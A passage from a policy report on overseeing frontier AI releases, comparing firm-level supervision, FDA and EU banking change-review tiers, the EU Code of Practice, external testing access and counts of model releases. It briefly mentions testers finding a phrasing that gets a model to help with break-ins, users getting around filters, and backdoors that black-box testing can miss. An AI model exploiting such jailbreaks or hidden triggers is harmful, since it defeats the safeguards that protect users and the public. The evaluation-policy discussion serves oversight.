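The administration and the companies set deadlines on 3 December, Channel NewsAsia reported. By the end of that month, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards in place and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft"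 to the agreement, which Semafor still calls nonbinding. The accord provides no penalty for missing a deadline, though doing so would embarrass a company.

The accord's clause on hacking closely fits the Hugging Face case and applies during training as well as after release. The weakness is that each company hires the auditor responsible for finding its faults.

### Sound firms and dangerous models

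A well-run company can still release a dangerous model. Its staff may follow every procedure and miss a fault, or find one and misjudge how serious it is.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow rules about models within a wider system of oversight. For example, the law could require an independent audit before a major release. It could also let the supervisor stop a release, though that would give it a veto to use occasionally. Without such powers, supervision protects the public only if careful procedures usually produce safe models. An AI supervisor lacks the accident record that aviation regulators have, so it might inspect the wrong things. An authority that approved each model might not do better, since METR struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol even with good access.

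Supervisors can also become too sympathetic to the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. A supervisor would deal with the same few developers for years and depend on them for technical information. Much of its work would be confidential, whereas outsiders can see a decision to approve or refuse a product. Experts also move between government and AI developers. Ball joined the White House after writing the paper with Ramakrishnan, and now works at OpenAI. One of Ziosi's co-authors has moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves make a supervisor's independence harder to protect, though they don't show that anyone acted improperly, and a supervisor that refused to hire people with industry experience would understand very little.

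Ball proposes replacing a central regulator with competing private ones, each authorised by the government. A developer could choose to accept oversight from one of them in return for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of its models. If one regulator became too close to the industry, there would be others. But developers might pick the most lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards still need a government willing to act against a lax regulator. Published reports and legal protection for whistleblowers also help by letting outsiders see some of what the regulator sees.

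The spending threshold can miss new entrants. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare small companies, but Ball also expects any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A year later, on that estimate, a newcomer could reproduce a billion-dollar capability for about $100 million, far below the threshold. Caputo also expects more companies to build frontier models if progress depends less on huge pretraining runs. Under California's revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but few sales would escape the heavier duties, though it would still have to publish transparency reports.

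Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading firms will need special attention whatever less advanced developers do, because some risks will be new or more severe at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models developed behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of companies could build such models, a second set of firm-level rules might cover them. If almost anyone could, governments would need to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Pre-approval could in principle cover a cheap model from an unknown firm, but only if the law had a reliable way to identify it as dangerous, and compute thresholds do not provide one.

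### Who judges the model

Under firm-level supervision, someone still has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, though that decision is mostly left to the company. SB 53 requires a report on each new model, and the accord requires companies to monitor what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their system would have to deal with many of the same questions as model-based regulation.

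There are good reasons to leave the release decision with the developer. The company knows the model best and can test it throughout training. It can also hire more staff as it releases more models, which a public agency may not be able to do. But the company earns money from releasing models and is competing with rivals, so the supervisor has to check who can stop a release, whether they have ever done so, and whether the tests could have found a serious fault.

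California lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and Illinois's audits are annual. A company that releases a model every few weeks would make many decisions between two audits. An auditor might conclude in December that the company should have held back a model it released in March, but by then customers would have moved on to a newer one.

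## The case for tiered review

An annual audit comes too late to stop a dangerous release, but a veto over every release would delay changes that carry almost no risk. Tiered review applies the veto only to large changes, so it needs a rule for distinguishing them from small ones, and Salvador did not supply one.

In May 2026, the White House was considering whether to vet models before release. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, argued that a permission rule would be good, and eventually necessary, if it covered only the biggest models from the leading developers and used formal procedures that were hard to abuse. He expected officials to improvise instead, which would favour well-connected companies and leave everyone unable to plan. Published tiers would at least tell developers in advance which releases need permission.

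The argument for tiered review depends on evidence carrying over from one version to the next. If a regulator has studied a product closely and the maker changes one part of it, most of what the regulator learned should still be true. Medical and banking regulators have worked on this assumption for years and had to write rules for the cases where it fails.

### How the FDA sorts changes to a device

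In the United States, the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA) from the FDA. After that, the maker generally has to file a supplement before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The supplement only has to contain the information needed to support the change. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes several routes:

| Change | Route | When the maker may go ahead |
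|---|---|---|
| New use, or a significant change in design or performance, that needs substantial clinical data | Panel-track supplement | After a full review, sometimes with an outside panel |
| Significant change to components, materials, software or labelling, where the original clinical data still apply | 180-day supplement | After an in-depth review and approval |
| Minor change to design, software, sterilisation or labelling | Real-time supplement | After the FDA and the maker review it together, usually at a meeting |
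| Change to a manufacturing method that affects safety or effectiveness | 30-day notice | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it finds the notice inadequate |
| Certain labelling and manufacturing changes that make the device safer | Special supplement | Once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies, without waiting for approval |
| Change that does not affect safety or effectiveness | Annual report or the maker's own records | At once |

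Some changes are too large for any of these routes. The maker may need a completely new application if the device will treat a different group of patients or if the new design amounts to a new generation of the device. A 180-day review may be extended by up to another 180 days if the maker adds significant new data partway through. Real-time review is much quicker, and in 2008 the FDA told makers that it would fax its decision within five working days of the meeting.

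The review route for a changed device depends mainly on what data would show that it is safe. A change that looks modest to an engineer may still need a full review if it raises a new kind of safety question or if there is no accepted way to test it. Few tests for dangerous behaviour in frontier AI are accepted in this way, so an AI regulator that copied the rule strictly might send most updates to full review.

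If the FDA doesn't respond to a 30-day notice within that time, the maker can go ahead with the change. If the notice is inadequate but contains the right kind of data, it becomes a 135-day supplement. A maker that tries to pass off a larger change as a small one could therefore lose more than three months.

Companies can make safety improvements before the FDA approves them, because waiting would leave patients with the less safe version. The FDA's examples include a new warning and an extra inspection step in the factory. An AI developer that discovers a way around its own safeguards has the same reason to fix the problem before completing the paperwork.

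### Approving changes in advance

Companies that make AI-based medical software often want to retrain it as they collect more data, and filing a supplement each time would be slow. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again.

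According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts. The first describes each planned change and how well the changed software should perform. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks. The FDA's 2025 edition keeps this structure.

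Suppose a company makes software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. It plans to retrain the software on pictures from more clinics, and commits to a minimum detection rate on images from clinics that supplied none of the training data. If the retrained version meets that rate, the company can release it. The plan does not cover extending the software to diagnose a different disease. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that changes outside the plan, or made in a different way from the one it describes, can still require a new submission.

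The FDA recommends that these plans include only a "limited number" of changes, each described specifically enough to test, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). The maker should also state whether each change will happen automatically or by hand, when it will happen, and how many of the devices already in use will receive it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned that a model which keeps learning would leave no finished version to approve. The FDA's guidance, which covers software that updates itself automatically, partly addresses this. The agency approves a plan that limits how the software may change and sets the tests each new version must pass, so it does not have to wait for a final version.

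A frontier developer would struggle to write such a plan for a general upgrade. A company retraining cancer software knows what it wants the software to do better, but one training a general-purpose model to reason for longer may not know which abilities will improve, or by how much. Advance approval would suit narrower work better, such as routine updates to the filters that screen a model's answers.

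The 2022 law also limits gradual drift in the standard for new devices. Many lower-risk devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the maker of the existing device has changed it under a plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally authorised. Without that rule, a series of small changes could move the standard a long way without any reviewer having approved the total change.

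Flu vaccines change even more predictably. The virus keeps mutating, so last winter's vaccine may not match the strains now spreading. Each February, experts at the World Health Organization recommend strains for the next northern winter, and the FDA then chooses the strains for American vaccines. Licensed manufacturers file a supplement for the new strains. The FDA must approve it but does not require a new clinical trial for an ordinary strain change. Doses are usually ready by late summer. In 2009 the FDA also approved vaccines against the new pandemic H1N1 virus as strain changes.

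This works because almost everything else about the vaccine stays the same, including the manufacturing process, and because the FDA has decades of experience with earlier strain changes. AI developers don't make any change quite as regular. Training a model on new data resembles a strain change only if the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same, and developers can't assume it will.

### Changes to a bank's risk models

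Banks are the usual example of firm-level supervision, but their supervisors also approve individual statistical models that banks use to measure their own risk. A bank must have enough capital to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. In the EU, banks can get permission to use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A lower risk estimate lets a bank hold less capital, so supervisors have good reason to be suspicious of model changes that lower the estimate.

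Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 529/2014, a bank needs permission for some changes to its approved credit-risk models, must report others beforehand, and can report the rest afterwards. Some kinds of change, such as a new definition of default, always need permission. For others, the category depends on how much the change reduces the bank's risk-weighted exposure, which is its lending adjusted for risk.

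Under the thresholds adopted in 2014, a bank needs permission if the reduction is at least 1.5 percent for the whole banking group, or at least 15 percent for the loans that the model covers. If the reduction is below both thresholds but at least 5 percent for those loans, the bank must give notice two months before the change. The regulation also lists kinds of change that need advance notice whatever their size. The bank reports all other changes after making them, at least once a year.

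Suppose a mortgage model covers €10 billion of a group's €200 billion in risk-weighted exposure. If a new version lowers the mortgage figure to €9.2 billion, an 8 percent cut, the bank must give advance notice. If it lowers the figure to €8.4 billion, a 16 percent cut, the bank needs permission, even though the group's total falls by only 0.8 percent.

These thresholds count only reductions, because the main danger is a model that makes the bank look safer than it is. An AI regulator could similarly focus on changes that increase a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard. The regulation also prohibits banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, and a bank that is unsure which category applies must choose the stricter one.

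A bank can run its old and new models on the same loans and compare two amounts in euros. AI developers can also run two models on the same tests, but no single score measures how much more dangerous the new one is.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has a rough version of tiers for AI, but it doesn't require any authority to approve a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which was finalized in July 2025 and gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the EU AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*.

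A developer that signs the Code must assess a model's risks in full before putting it on the market. It describes the results in a Model Report, which includes its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the developer to send the report to the European AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report. The full report might therefore arrive three weeks after the model's release.

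Further training, new tools or more computing power during use might seriously undermine the developer's original reasons for calling a model acceptably safe. If so, the developer must repeat the full assessment and finish updating the report before it offers the changed model. The AI Office gets access to the updated report within five business days. A change that leaves those reasons intact does not require an immediate update.

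The developer's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip an update if it has not changed the model or will release a more capable one in less than a month. A company that releases models every few weeks could often use the second exception, though each new model would need its own report.

Developers get lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also understand the reference model well enough and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

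The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk where the developer wants to use the exemption:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On quick benchmark tests of both general ability and abilities related to that risk, the model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
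- The developer knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The developer has to leave a safety margin for uncertain measurements and justify the comparison in its Model Report. In return, it does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not need to provide the six-monthly updates. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish a summary of the report.

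The benchmark condition limits how useful this is for point releases, which developers usually make to improve on the previous version. A smaller, cheaper model is a more natural candidate. OpenAI's Terra and Luna, for instance, might qualify by comparison with Sol. An older model that was already on sale in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. If a reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, and the model that relied on the reference can stay on the market in the meantime.

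The Model Report must also outline the developer's plans for developing the model over the next six months and what new safeguards it plans. This is much looser than an FDA change plan, because the developer sets no pass marks for future versions and receives no permission for them.

### Matching access to the size of the change

Tiers can also determine how closely outsiders examine a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access and suggests which kinds of release each might suit.

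The first level suits a minor update or a low-risk model. Testers get black-box access, so they can prompt the model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. They can also read its written reasoning, use a version without safety training and switch off the filters. The developer provides basic information about the training data and its own test results, and more detail about the safeguards.

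For a significant jump in capability, Charnock and colleagues suggest grey-box access, which lets testers train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The developer also explains its testing methods in detail. The third level, white-box access, lets testers examine and alter the model's internal calculations and read the developer's full internal test reports. It might suit a step change in capability, especially if the decision to release depends on the results.

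METR's access to Sol looks shallower on this scale than it may have sounded. The raw reasoning and the version without guardrails both belong to the first level, even though OpenAI called Sol a next-generation model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer the second level. The third level would be more experimental, because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on closed models.

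These levels differ more in the depth of testing than in its length. Even the first level allows at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most tests under the Code. If a developer waited for testing to finish, a minor update would have simpler tests but still take about four weeks.

Deeper access could partly make up for a shorter testing window. For example, testers who can see a model's probabilities need fewer repeated runs to get a reliable estimate. But using the extra access usually takes more time, so a regulator could not simply substitute deeper access for time. Some faults are also very hard to find without access to the model's internals. Testers with only black-box access might miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently, even if they could read all the training data.

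### An illustration with three tiers

The scheme below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It combines the FDA's waiting periods, the banks' rules against splitting changes, and the Code's comparison with a reference model, which here is the last version to pass a full review. The developer chooses the tier, and the authority can move a release to a stricter one.

| | Full review | Short review | Notice |
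|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A newly pretrained model; a score more than two percentage points above the reference on any agreed test of dangerous ability; publication of the weights; or removal of a safeguard that the approval relied on | Any other change to the weights, new tools, or a weaker safeguard | A stronger safeguard, with no change to the weights |
| **Evidence** | The developer's full risk assessment, and outside tests of the final checkpoint with grey-box access | A comparison with the reference, and outside black-box tests of the safeguards | A description of the change, with test results from before and after |
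| **Time limit** | 30 days, and no release without approval | Seven days, after which the developer may release unless the authority objects | The developer acts at once and reports within five business days |

A new flagship such as GPT-6 Astra would go straight to full review. Suppose that on day 20 outside testers find a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to help with break-ins it should refuse. The developer fixes the fault in six days and submits a new checkpoint. Restarting the 30 days would be the most cautious response, but it would give developers a reason to dispute late findings instead of fixing the faults. The authority could instead take ten days to repeat the affected tests and a sample of the others. If the model passed, it would be ready for release on day 36.

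Two months later, the developer trains the flagship further to improve its coding and releases the result under a new decimal number. On a test of finding flaws in software, the flagship scored 40 percent and the update scores 41.5. The difference is within the margin, so the update gets a seven-day review. The next update gains another 1.5 points, which puts it three points above the flagship, so it needs a full review. If the authority compared each version only with the one before it, five such updates could add 7.5 points without a full review.

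The two-point margin is arbitrary. When models are improving quickly, most minor releases might exceed it, and the short review would save little time. A wider margin would save more time but let larger gains through with only a brief check. The short tests could also miss a change that matters. Still, the authority would only have to decide how much evidence an update needs, not whether it is a new model, a question Ball and Ramakrishnan consider very difficult. It could also ask for more evidence before the seven days ended.

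A changed safeguard could fall into any of the three tiers. If the developer learns that users have found a way around a filter, it can tighten the filter immediately and report the change the following week. It might also want to loosen the filter because it blocks legitimate security work, a problem OpenAI checked for during the preview of Sol. That would weaken a safeguard and require a short review. Removing the filter for some customers would require a full review if the original approval had relied on it, even though the weights were the same. Many updates would block more of some requests and fewer of others, and for those the authority could borrow the banking rule and apply the stricter tier.

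## How many releases would need approval

Tiered review saves work only if few releases need a full review. For a veto over every model to be practical, the authority must be able to review them all. Either way, someone first has to decide what counts as one release.

Anthropic's launch of 9 November 2026 could count as one release or two. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes two products that run on the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has no such blocks, and Anthropic limits it to organisations it has vetted. An authority that approved only weights would have had one model to review, but an authority that approved weights and safeguards together would have had two products to review.

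The count can also rise if each version or setting of a model is counted separately. GPT-5.2 had three versions, called Instant, Thinking and Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra five times, once for each level of effort the model can put into a problem. The model's scores range from 43 at the lowest level to 57 at the highest.

### Three counts for one year

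The table covers the twelve months from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026. Two of the counts use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's list of scored models ends on 13 August 2026, so those two counts are incomplete after that date.

| Definition | What counts as one release | Releases in the twelve months | Typical gap |
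|---|---|---|---|
| New capability record | A date on which a model took first place on the ECI | At least 6 | About seven weeks |
| Flagship release | A new version of a top model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta, with same-day models counted once | At least 23 | About 16 days |
| Notable release | Every model on the ECI list, including point releases and small models | 63 by 13 August, or about 90 for the year at that rate | About 4 days |

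On these figures, an authority would have about 15 times as many releases to review under the widest definition as under the narrowest.

### Models that set a record

The six record dates belong to GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Five of the six are OpenAI models. Astra came out after the list ended, but its score on Epoch's page for the model was 167 points, well above Fable 5's 162.5.

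The data are more complete for the year from 4 September 2025 to 3 September 2026. This period adds GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, bringing the total to eight dates on which a model set a record. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, may have set a record on a ninth. Some launches included two models that both beat the previous best, and counting those models separately gives at least 11 records. Including Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 brings the total to 13. Opus 4.6 scored just above or just below the old record, depending on the version of the index.

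GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. In the year to September 2026, the gaps between new records ranged from 23 to 86 days.

Some of these records rest on differences of a point or less. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. An Epoch AI analysis published in early July still had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, but by September Epoch AI had Fable 5 ahead again by 0.8. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, and the uncertainty around each score is several points wide. Whether a release sets a record also depends on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on 9 September, so Astra set no record on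 that index.

Record scores are a useful measure of the pace of progress but a poor legal trigger, because a developer would need to know before release whether its model required approval, and outsiders usually score a model after it is available.

A record rule would also miss models that officials care about. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model never held the record because it scored 161.1, slightly less than Fable 5. The rule would also have missed every Chinese model since 2023, because American developers have built every record-holder since then, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, but a model that far behind the record may still be dangerous.

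### Flagship releases

Counting flagships avoids some of these problems, since a developer knows which of its models it is selling as its best. The count of 23 consists of these releases:

| Developer | Flagship releases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | 8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | 6 |
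| xAI | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Spark 1.2 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | 2 |

Most of the dates come from the ECI list. The dates for the later models come from news reports, which give 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and 30 September for Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

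Two more releases, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, might belong in the table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with Fable 5.2, so it must have appeared after 9 November, which may be too late for these twelve months. The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, a Russian news report from November, names Gemini 4 Carbon as a rival to Fable, but Carbon's release date and place in Google's range are unclear.

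The total also depends on whether each developer's second line of models is counted. The table excludes Flash, which Google sells as its faster, cheaper family. But Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 on the ECI in August, against 154.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so for a time Google's cheaper model was also its highest-scoring. Counting the five Flash releases would raise the total to 28. Fable became Anthropic's top line in June, and excluding the two Opus models released after that would lower the total to 21. A law that applied only to "flagship" models would give developers a reason to call a powerful model something else.

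### Everything else

The wider list of 63 models includes 38 from American developers, 24 from Chinese developers and one from the French company Mistral. They were released on 49 separate dates. Some are small models that few people would call frontier AI. Google's Gemma 4, for example, scored 142.4, about the same as o1, the best model of December 2024. It would be hard to justify reviewing Gemma 4 as thoroughly as Fable 5 unless the concern was that anyone could download it.

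Leaving out every release that looks like a minor update would be a mistake, though. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4 Pro in April, and it scored 149.2. In August, DeepSeek released a new version that differed in name only by its date and scored 155.2. This six-point gain was nearly twice the gain from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, which had a new version number and set a record.

### Why published tallies disagree

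*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 8 flagship releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 up to 16 July. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days to 8. The count depends heavily on the rules for what to include. For the first six and a half months of 2026, this report's flagship rule gives 14 releases, Segreto counts 23, and the ECI list has 49.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of developers. Segreto includes the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which together released five models on the ECI list in that period. Most of the rest probably comes from mid-range models. Segreto gives Anthropic an average gap of 29 days in 2026, which matches the release dates if Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet models count as flagships. The ECI list is even longer because it includes more developers and counts each member of a family separately, so GPT-5.6, which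 Segreto counts as one release, appears as three models.

The tally also has an error. Segreto says Meta had not released a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and an update in July.

The acceleration looks smaller at any one company. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and then to 29, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35, but Google's grew in 2026. Segreto acknowledges that the industry-wide gap shrank largely because more developers are competing, and that gaps within companies shrank partly because they switched from rare big launches to frequent point releases. Companies can make that switch only once, so there is little reason to trust the projection of a new model every day by about 2030.

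For an authority, however, it makes no difference whether the extra applications come from faster developers or from more of them.

### Releases come in bunches

Models are released at uneven intervals, which an average gap doesn't show. The ECI list has one model from January 2026 and 13 from April. Between 8 and 16 July, five developers released eight models.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four flagship models in the four weeks from 13 November to 11 December 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. This was partly a reaction to competition. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, OpenAI paused less important projects and sped up the release of GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. The model launched 23 days after Google's.

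Early September 2026 was busier still. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. An authority staffed for an average month would have had applications from three rivals almost at once, and each company would have had a strong interest in not getting its answer last.

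Mandatory approval might spread the launches out, because a company could no longer bring a release forward by three weeks without the authority's cooperation. But it could also make the bunching worse if developers rushed to file before their rivals.

### Models that never appear in a count

Release counts leave out models that developers use internally or share with a few partners. Anthropic let selected partners use Fable 5.2 for some time before the public launch, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report. On launch day, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a mathematical proof obtained with an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic would not say whether the model was Fable 5.2. If partner access counts as release, an authority may have to approve a model weeks before its public launch.

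Some of the unreleased models are evidently better than the public ones. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, METR measured faster progress than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The number of such models at each developer is not public.

Unannounced updates are even harder to count. If five developers each adjusted a model's weights once a week, roughly the frequency Ball describes, they would produce about 260 changed versions a year. That figure is only an illustration, since there is no public log to check it against. To find the true number, an authority would have to require developers to report every change, including those that needed no review.

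### The forecast for compute thresholds

A compute threshold would avoid arguments about which models count as flagships or set records. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would cross such thresholds by the end of 2028.

They began with the total computing power the world would devote to AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record of training suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 percent of this computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

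Kumar and Manning then divided the total training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of it, and models in the next tenfold band down used about 9 percent. Data from 2017 to 2023 showed a similar pattern, so they assumed it would continue. They let the largest model's share of each year's total vary between 5 and 50 percent. In each of 1,000 simulation runs, they drew models at random in each size band until the computing power ran out.

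The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, and the third counts only each year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, total by year end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, total by year end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
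| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

An authority that approves new models cares mostly about how many are released each year. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives roughly 17 new models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. About 32, 40 and 48 new models would exceed the EU's lower threshold in those years.

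A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. A threshold tied to the largest model rises with the frontier, so the number of models it covers stays fairly constant. If the largest model so far took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold of one-tenth that amount would cover new models above 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Once somebody trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could reset it every three months.

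When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within their intervals, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had built the model with data from those same years. Their source, a database of notable models, leaves out many smaller ones, so the medians are probably too low. The forecast also counts only each model's first release. If a law treated each later update of a large model as a new model, the number of approvals could be much higher.

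A proper check against events isn't yet possible. When Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, about 30 public models had crossed 10<sup>25</sup> operations and two had crossed 10<sup>26</sup>. A later count would require figures for the computing power used to train the newest models, and the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of record-holders have none for GPT-5.5, Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The growth in releases is consistent with more models crossing the thresholds, but many of those releases are updates or small models that may not have needed a large new training run.

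The available estimates suggest that even an accurate forecast would be a poor guide to how many important models a threshold covers. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If that is right, the best model of August 2025 was below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. It would have narrowly exceeded a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier with an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, was slightly below even the EU's threshold, although it scored within a point of GPT-5.

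A moving threshold would keep the number of reviews more predictable, but a model as capable as one that needed approval two years earlier could be released without it, even though it might be just as dangerous. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of computing power or from how close a model is to the frontier. For an ability such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, the absolute level seems more important, unless defences have since improved.

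## How long drug and device reviews take, and why

An authority that reviewed only flagship models would have had at least 23 to review in the year to November 2026. That is not many by the standards of drug regulation, since the FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2024. But the FDA takes months to review each drug, and the detailed figures it publishes help explain how it spends that time.

### Targets for new drugs

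Drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews since 1992, and in return the FDA has committed to deadlines. When a company applies to sell a new drug, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Under the current agreement, the FDA aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months of the end of that period. It gives priority review to drugs that could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition, and for these the target is six months, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The targets are therefore 12 and 8 months from the day the company applies. If the company sends in major new material during the review, the deadline can move back by three months, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*.

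The FDA usually keeps to these deadlines. Its *Performance Report to Congress* records that the agency met all ten of its review targets for applications from fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). The median first decision therefore came within 12 months for standard review and 8 months for priority review, leaving aside any extended deadlines.

The FDA approved 76 percent of that year's priority applications and 68 percent of its standard ones in the first round of review. The other companies had to answer the FDA's objections and apply again, or give up. The target for a second review is two months if the new material is minor and six months if it is substantial. A standard application could therefore take 26 months if it fails after 12 months, the company spends eight months producing new data, and the second review takes six.

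### Devices, and the days that don't count

Medical devices reach the American market by three main routes. A 510(k) is for a device similar to one already on sale. De Novo classification is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices.

The figures below come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) and cover applications received in fiscal year 2024. The FDA had decided nearly all of these by the end of June 2026, whereas the averages for later years still leave out many of the slowest cases. The FDA reports the 40th and 60th percentiles instead of the median, which lies between them.

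| Route | Target | Average days with the FDA | Average days with the company | Average total | Median total lies between | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 95% within 90 days | 75 | 69 | 144 | 101 and 158 | 3,027 |
| De Novo | 70% within 150 days | 121 | 126 | 248 | 255 and 284 | 72 |
| PMA without an outside panel | 90% within 180 days | 171 | 149 | 320 | 236 and 327 | 63 |

The PMA row also includes the largest changes to devices that already had approval.

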